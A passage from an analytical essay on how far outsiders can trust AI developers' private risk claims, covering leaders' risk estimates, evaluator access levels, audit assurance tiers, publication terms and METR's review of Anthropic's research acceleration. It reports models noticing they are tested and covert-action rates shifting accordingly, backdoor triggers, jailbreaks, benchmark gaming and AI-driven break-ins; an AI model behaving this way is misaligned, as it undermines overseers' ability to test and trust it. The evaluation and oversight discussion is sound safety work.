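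Amodei more or less confirms that caution helps Anthropic hire. He writes that it has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Rivals then become more interested in the same practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

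Over 1,100 employees signed a letter about the pace of AI, and a leader who shared their concern would appeal to many of them more than one who mocked it. The prospectus lists the risk that staff who joined for the safety mission will lose trust in management. Warnings can therefore help a company hire and keep staff even when they annoy politicians. That doesn't make the warnings insincere, since a leader who is really worried would also want to hire other worried people.

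Together, the events of 2026 make it hard to believe that the warnings are only talk. But these events are much weaker evidence that the alarm is based on private data, because someone who became afraid after reading a philosophy book would also pause training.

### Fear that came before the data

Several leaders were afraid of AI before they had any private data, when no company had anything like today's models. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk, another of its founders, had called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was asked in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to have very bad consequences and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

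These leaders also founded their companies partly out of fear of AI. Altman and Musk presented OpenAI as a safer alternative to leaving AI to others, and Népszava reports that Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic because he thought OpenAI should be more careful. So founders' estimates may be high partly because people who feared AI chose to found these companies.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 capable researchers strongly fear AI. If 20% of those 50 start AI companies because of their fear, and 2% of the other 950 start them for ordinary reasons, there will be 10 founders who strongly fear AI and 19 who don't. About a third of founders will strongly fear AI, compared with 5% of researchers, before any founder has seen private evidence.

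Selection can also favor people who worry less, since those who find the danger unbearable may refuse to work on AI and those who think it harmless may be drawn to the money. Nobody knows the net effect on a developer's staff as a whole, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about AI before they started those companies.

Outside researchers give somewhat lower estimates than the leaders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, and the average was 9%. Leaders who say 10–25% are well above that median, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, also put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. In a forecasting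 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

If the leaders' higher figures came from private evidence, we would expect the figures to have changed as the evidence came in. Amodei said 10–25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025, and in 2026 he stopped giving a number. His estimate hardly changed while models went from writing short passages of code to doing much of Anthropic's programming. Researchers' median estimate also stayed at 5% in surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most people's estimates of the total risk seem to come from publicly available general arguments about intelligence and control.

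Amodei's opinion about what to do has changed a great deal. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind over a few months in 2026, for the two reasons in his September essay. His alarm seems informed. A person can also become more worried about the next two years without raising his estimate of the total risk, if he has only learned that the danger will come sooner.

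But outsiders can judge both of his reasons for themselves. One was an attack at another company, which METR, Redwood Research and Hugging Face had written about. The other was the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR later measured at about twice the earlier rate.

METR's measurement is the best evidence that insiders' warnings have reflected private information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that nobody should have been surprised by it, because people at the companies "were already shouting from the rooftops" that progress was speeding up. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026. Anyone who had given more weight to the insiders' warnings would have come closer to predicting METR's result.

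This success was on a narrow question, though. Employees could see how fast their models were improving, and a reviewer with access could check it. A 20% estimate of catastrophe also depends on whether safety research can keep up and how governments will react, and nobody has scored insiders on such judgments.

### Low risk for each model and high risk in total

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models as "very low" or "low", while its chief executive has put the overall chance of disaster as high as 25%. One person can consistently believe both, even though they can look like contradictory messages for different audiences.

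If each new model has a chance r of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk from n models is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose five companies each release four important models a year for five years, making 100 in all. If each model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.5%, and at 0.5% per model it is 39%.

Later models will probably be more dangerous than current ones. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and doubles with every generation because capabilities grow faster than safeguards. The eighth model would then have a risk of 12.8%, and the total risk over all eight generations would be 23%. A leader who expected this could truthfully call today's model very safe and the coming years very dangerous.

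If the safety of all 100 models depends on the same thing, such as whether a common training method works, the total risk could be little more than the risk from a single model. The ratings also cover only Anthropic's models, whereas Amodei was talking about AI from every developer, including developers he considers less careful.

The two estimates are compatible, so outsiders shouldn't use one to dismiss the other. They also shouldn't take a "very low" risk rating for the newest model as reassurance about the plan to build the next seven.

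### Whether to believe alarms more readily than reassurances

The most obvious reason to give alarms more weight than reassurances is that developers usually gain from reassuring people. Amodei has made a similar point about his own industry, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. In the cheap-talk example, the developer's warning was also more informative to the regulator than its reassurance, because it covered a narrower range of risks.

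A second reason, unrelated to motives, is that a developer can back up an alarm about its current model with a single clear example, which others may be able to check. One break-in, for instance, proves that a model can break into computers. No single example could back up a reassurance, and even 10,000 tests without a break-in wouldn't prove that the model is incapable of one.

The alarms that get the most attention are forecasts, and a forecast of a 20% chance of catastrophe is as hard to check as a rating of "very low" risk, because both are compatible with nothing happening for years. Alarms can also attract staff and publicity, and many of the people who raise them were afraid to begin with. If outsiders always believed alarms and never reassurances, their estimates of the risk could only go up, even if the news from the companies was mostly good.

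Outsiders would do better to ask how much a statement could hurt the speaker. When Anthropic announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations, it admitted specific harm to victims who could complain. That announcement deserves more trust than a general statement that AI might end humanity, which is much more frightening but gives no one grounds to complain.

By the same test, METR's agreement that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low is fairly believable, because it didn't obviously serve METR's interests. Huang had an interest in saying 0%, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. He would probably have said something similar whether the true figure was 0.1% or 10%, so his statement should barely change anyone's estimate. Zero is also an odd estimate for any event that isn't impossible, and Dina notes that the developers themselves don't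 use it.

Acting on an alarm can be sensible even if you don't believe it. The official in the earlier example gained 10 units by allowing a safe model and lost 100 by allowing a dangerous one, so she should block any model with more than about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Suppose she starts at 5% and hears an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 2.6. Her estimate rises to 12% and she blocks the release, though she still thinks the model is probably safe. A reassurance of equal strength would take her from 12% back to 5%. She treats the two as equally good evidence, and is cautious because the possible loss is so large.

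The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If blocking a safe model lost 100 units instead of 10, she should allow a model unless the chance that it was dangerous was above 50%. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts delayed medical treatments among the harms of going too slowly. He also worries that authoritarian governments would take the lead.

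### Why a high estimate doesn't justify trusting the decision to continue

A leader's decision to continue despite a high estimate of catastrophe does not show that he knows continuing is worth the danger, because the decision does not follow from the estimate alone. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Of these reasons, only his belief that AI can be built safely is a claim about the technology, and only part of the evidence for it is private.

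A leader who wants to continue developing AI has to compare the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if his company continues and 22% if it stops, because more careless rivals would take its place. He concludes that continuing is safer. An outsider who agrees about the 20%, but thinks that stopping would slow the whole race and reduce the risk to 18%, reaches the opposite conclusion. They disagree about how rivals and governments would respond if the company stopped. The leader's test results don't settle that, and his shares and position give him a strong interest in concluding that the company should continue.

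Selection also affects leaders' belief that building AI is justified more than it affects their fear of AI. People who feared AI and decided that nobody should build it didn't found AI companies, and some leaders who changed their minds have left. Those who remain in charge all think that continuing is justified, and they would think so whether or not it was true. Under Goldman's formula, their agreement therefore adds almost no evidence.

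Amodei holds that careful work can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks he "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Its founders could probably make that decision, since they jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the stockholder vote. But they would have to conclude that their life's work had been a mistake, which is hard even for honest people.

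The public also has choices that a single company lacks. A leader can continue or stop alone, while a government can require every company in its territory to slow down and can negotiate with other countries. If the risk under a general slowdown were 10%, both the leader and the outsider in the example would prefer it to what they have now. Amodei has asked for laws to bring about something like this. Karpf goes further, arguing that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power", since a danger that large is a reason for someone other than the competitors to decide how fast to go.

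## What outsiders are allowed to see

The fourth premise of the argument for deferring is that outsiders can't get a developer's evidence or check its claims. Whether this is true depends on the claim and the outsider. A METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic can check things that a university professor can't, and there are some claims that nobody can check yet, not even the developer that makes them.

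### Four sorts of claim

Anyone with an account can check claims about how a released product behaves. If a developer says that its chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, users can try to get the instructions out of it, and one success refutes the claim. But public products are a poor guide to what the underlying model could do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide the model's abilities, and that query limits can leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. Such testing also can't start until the product is released.

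Outsiders need special access to check claims about what a model can do without its safeguards. For example, an outsider who doubted the result of Anthropic's bioweapons trial would need the version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, which Anthropic doesn't sell, and would have to run her own trial.

Outsiders can't check claims about what a company did by using its model, even if their access is unlimited. METR could show that Anthropic had overstated the result of its staff survey only because Anthropic gave it the survey's wording and told it how people had answered. Checking a claim that a company followed its own rules before a release likewise requires access to internal documents or staff.

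Nobody has a good way to check some of the most important claims, such as that a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it could misbehave without consequences. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether the models just learned to game them in training. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science.

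Opening the developer's files to outsiders wouldn't settle some safety claims. That is no reason to defer on them, because the developer's staff can't check them either. Secrecy matters most for claims that special access or internal records could settle.

### From queries to internal records

The simplest way to test a model is to send it questions and read the answers, which evaluators call black-box access. The case against relying on this goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Casper also co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper, which draws on the earlier argument. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so their results depend on how skilfully they choose them. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers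 that switch on bad behaviour).

Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular five-word phrase, and each word could be any of 10,000. There are 10^20 possible phrases, so a tester who tried a million a day would need about 270 billion years to try them all.

A developer can give testers more than this in several ways, and each helps with a different problem.

**Versions without safeguards.** The developer can give outside testers a version of the model that it never trained to refuse requests, and turn off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Testers can then tell whether the model is unable to do something or is only refusing. This matters because safeguards can fail, and someone who stole the model could remove them.

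A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, may show that it held back on purpose or noticed that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have speculated about being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to see whether such thoughts changed its behaviour. Removing them raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them in other cases lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send queries could not have run this experiment, and might have accepted the lower rate as the model's normal behaviour.

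Some forms of what evaluators call grey-box access let testers see how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, the tester can work out the risk of that exact answer almost at once, though the model might word the same dangerous answer in many other ways. Testers may also be able to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own data. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do.

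**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes between reading a question and writing an answer. Testers with white-box access can search them for patterns associated with suspecting a test, even if the model never mentions its suspicion. Apollo reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of suspicion in the activations 6.5% of the time, but in the model's writing only 0.8% of the time. Apollo's work is testing models and it wants deeper access, so it has a stake in this finding. But the figures come from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to make its own model look harder to test.

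**Training records** help testers guess which dangerous things a model may have learned, and could show whether its safety training resembled the tests it later passed. They would also help answer Shlegeris's question about whether training puts pressure on the reasoning that overseers read.

Logs show how a model behaved when nobody was testing it. In interviews, staff can explain who wrote a document, what it leaves out and whether the company follows its policies. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in 2025, it used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

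Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three levels. Access Level 1 includes queries, versions without safeguards, reasoning traces and basic information about the model. Evaluators can use it to rule out obvious dangers, but little more. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests, so evaluators can test the safeguards harder and better estimate what the model can do. Access Level 3 adds activations and the developer's full internal reports and transcripts, so evaluators can confirm the company's published results. Even a clean result from Access Level 3 wouldn't prove a model safe. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box testing on a closed model.

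One kind of access can't simply replace another. An evaluator who had the complete training data but could only send queries to the model would still struggle to find a backdoor. More access also takes more time to use. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 working days for every level of access, including the most basic, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

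### What an audit can establish

An accurate test of one model can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues note that the company may run a riskier model internally, with wider permissions than the public one, or loosen a filter after the test. It may also guard its public product well but leave the computers that hold the model's weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much confidence each one can give about the company as a whole.

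| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor gets | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system, plus limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
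| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

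At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and can say whether it followed its release rules for a particular model, but she assumes that what she sampled is typical. For example, an auditor sampling Anthropic's logs would have found the January break-in only if her sample had included the test runs that the company's search left out.

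In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought developers could have AAL-1 audits immediately and AAL-2 audits by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. On that timeline, the audits available in 2026 all assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor. These audits can therefore replace a good deal of the trust outsiders place in a developer's competence, but much less of their trust in its honesty.

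Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the size at which SB-53's heavier duties begin, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which would get more work if audits became common. But he and his co-authors also concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high, which makes it less likely that they are overselling audits.

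### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who can see everything may still be allowed to publish very little. In September 2026, Amodei promised that evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the offer. According to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what such evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

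The report relied on unnamed sources, and the companies disputed parts of it. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. But Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

METR announced its own terms on 14 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could matter as much as access to documents, because an employee may be more willing to criticize a safety test if no manager is listening.

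The next day, Anthropic set out the terms of METR's employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. By Brundage and colleagues' standards, this arrangement is probably better than AAL-2 in its closeness to staff, but it falls short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine anything.

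Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is valuable because readers can trust a conclusion less if they learn that a redaction affected it. METR (2026) had already seen Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review.

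Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but not where the developer left evidence out entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any particular redactions in that section, although the section relied heavily on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

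METR has the best terms of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. A new evaluator could publish something dangerous by accident, especially in biology. But as long as Anthropic can block a report, outsiders can't treat the absence of a critical report as a good sign.

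OpenAI has set tighter terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions. The evaluators expected more openness in future evaluations.

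On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they didn't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. It called them a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge later.

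Developers can cooperate with outside evaluators without controlling what they write. For a report earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. A company could still keep the most damaging facts out of the report, but it couldn't change what METR concluded from them.

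Timing also affects how useful a review is. According to METR's list of updates, it published its review of Anthropic's February sabotage report a month after the report, and its review of the section on automated research in May. Its reviews of two parts of the August report came out on 20 October and 5 November. Until each review came out, anyone who had to act on Anthropic's judgment did so without METR's.

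### Who picks the evaluator

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any observer, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers to the public. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't choose its examiner.

A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators give unbiased estimates of a risk, with the same spread as the outsider's in the earlier example, a standard deviation of 0.8 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. On average, the lowest of the four estimates will be about 0.82 below the true value on that scale, which understates the risk by a factor of more than six. A developer that could predict which evaluator would give the lowest estimate could get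 this result by choosing that evaluator, without pressing anyone to change their findings.

METR is not an obvious choice for a company that wants leniency, since it had already called the evidence in one of Anthropic's reports inadequate. It also doesn't depend on the companies for money, and said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it needs the companies' permission to get access, so it lacks the continuity that Adan and colleagues consider necessary for independence.

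### Secrets, leaks and the answers to them

Developers worry that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues explain how some leaks could happen. A tester who sees a model's probabilities may work out parts of its architecture. A tester who fine-tunes the model or probes its filters learns how to defeat the safeguards, and the tester's notes would help an attacker who stole them. An evaluator who works with several companies may also pass on know-how unintentionally.

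Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a group that held several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

Other industries have developed ways to limit such risks. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, give testers accounts that expire, and record which files they open. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

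A newer idea is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where an evaluator can run a private test on a developer's private model without either seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in use, so it may be some time before enclaves can be used to settle disputes about the largest models.

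Some measures that protect secrets would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed letting the developer's staff watch embedded evaluators at work. Brundage and colleagues want tests kept hidden from the developer, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely but leave evaluators less able to compare developers.

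The objection is stronger for a model's architecture than for a count of the tests a company ran. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or can do as well without it. This would stop a company from publishing results that only it had the tools to produce, though outside evaluators still wouldn't have access to everything.

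Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Unexplained secrecy would then hurt a company, much as silence hurts the seller in Milgrom's model. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that outside evaluators can help confirm that internal tests measure what they are meant to. The dispute is mainly about how much these evaluators may see and what they may report.

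### What the law compels

Most of the access described so far exists because a developer agreed to it. As of December 2026, the law requires much less, mostly that companies show their evidence to officials.

| Rule | Who sees the evidence | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | Technical documentation on request, and access to the model itself if the Commission demands it |
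| EU code of practice, for companies that sign | AI Office and outside evaluators | Safety reports for the AI Office, and "appropriate" access for evaluators |
| California's SB-53 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Published summaries, regular summaries of internal risks, and serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Illinois' SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Enough for a yearly audit of whether the company complies |
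| White House accord, voluntary | External auditors or evaluators | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act covers models placed on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that an American company uses only internally.

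The code of practice explains how companies can meet the act's safety duties. It says that 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but leaves open what other access is "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think the code requires at least their Access Level 1, but admit that others may read it differently. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the act still applies to them.

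SB-53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risk, so a company can comply by saying that it involved none. Illinois will require outside audits, but only to check compliance.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but no court can enforce the accord. The federal government has sometimes had more influence without any formal rule. In June, it told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of the risk of cyberattacks, and Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this a de facto licensing regime and complained that it had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release. Officials who can delay a release are in a good position to ask for evidence,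 but they don't have to share it with anyone else.

An academic or a reporter has no general right to see more than an AI company publishes. A regulator may have such a right and still depend on what a company chooses to mention, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf, because they know the planes and the agency has too few engineers. Boeing gave the MAX software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and key officials at the agency did not know.

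A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also failed to pass on the result of a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. The test pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Delegation had worked for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that regulators should never rely on a manufacturer's knowledge. But the agency could have demanded the simulator result at any time, and didn't because it didn't know the result existed. An AI regulator with a right to any document would have the same problem unless its own staff or an independent evaluator knew the company well enough to tell it what to ask for.

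## Relying on reviewers who have seen the evidence

Most people will never examine a developer's private data, but they can defer to an outsider who has. That reviewer has much of the developer's information and less stake in the answer, so deferring to the reviewer seems better than deferring to the developer. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, though, often without seeing the same evidence. The fullest example so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026.

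### How METR measured the acceleration

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI itself, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to METR's summary, which Zvi quotes, the material it received included test scores for internal models, figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key employees. The scope was wide, but it left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data.

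The best-known result is that AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded from all its evidence that the pace had roughly doubled, but wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Inside access mattered least for the most quoted number, the amount by which Anthropic's progress has accelerated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7, well within METR's interval, even without the newest unreleased models. Access mattered more for working out what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before, and its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now makes 1.9 years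 of progress in a year, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

Outsiders have raised several objections to the 1.9 figure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), Rodriguez thinks the strongest comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. He thinks the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before once that jump is taken into account.

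The same scores can support both figures. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points in one year, which is 1.9 times the old rate. If 5 of those points came from a single large training run, the underlying rise was 14 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. Both readings give the same estimate of how good the models are now, but different estimates of how much they will improve over the next year.

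The starting rate could also be misleading. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 12.5 points a year, a rise of 19 points would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thought this could mean Anthropic had been catching up, or had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

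METR tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and nearly every version still gave a figure of around two. This makes it unlikely that one odd model or test produced the result. These checks don't answer Ord's objection, which is about what caused the scores to rise. They also can't show whether work that is hard to grade has sped up as much as work that is easy to grade, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

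### Why METR gave the staff polls little weight

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives twelvefold as the upper end of the answers. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

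That second reason would apply even if every answer were accurate. Suppose staff spend five weeks of a ten-week research project working and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the five weeks of work shrink to about three days, but the project still takes 5.4 weeks, making it only 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did the work instantly, the project would be only twice as fast. So a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true.

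People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down, so METR had good reason not to base its estimate on self-reports.

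A reader who deferred directly to Anthropic's staff might have taken the twelvefold figure at face value. METR saw the same polls and discounted them for reasons it could publish. Because anyone can follow METR's argument, the reviewer's contribution here doesn't depend on trust.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress and even the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

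*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report, includes METR's admission that the report fails to achieve what METR calls transparency of evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal for questions this important. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

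METR also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it all together. This makes the redactions matter more. If a hidden log showed that a model had broken into a computer, readers would lose little by hearing only the conclusion, since almost anyone who read the log would agree with it. When the evidence is ambiguous, the conclusion depends a good deal on who interprets it, so having many people look at the data would help most in cases like this one, where hardly anyone was able to.

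Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the day the report came out. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had decided correctly, but said the company was still weighing it.

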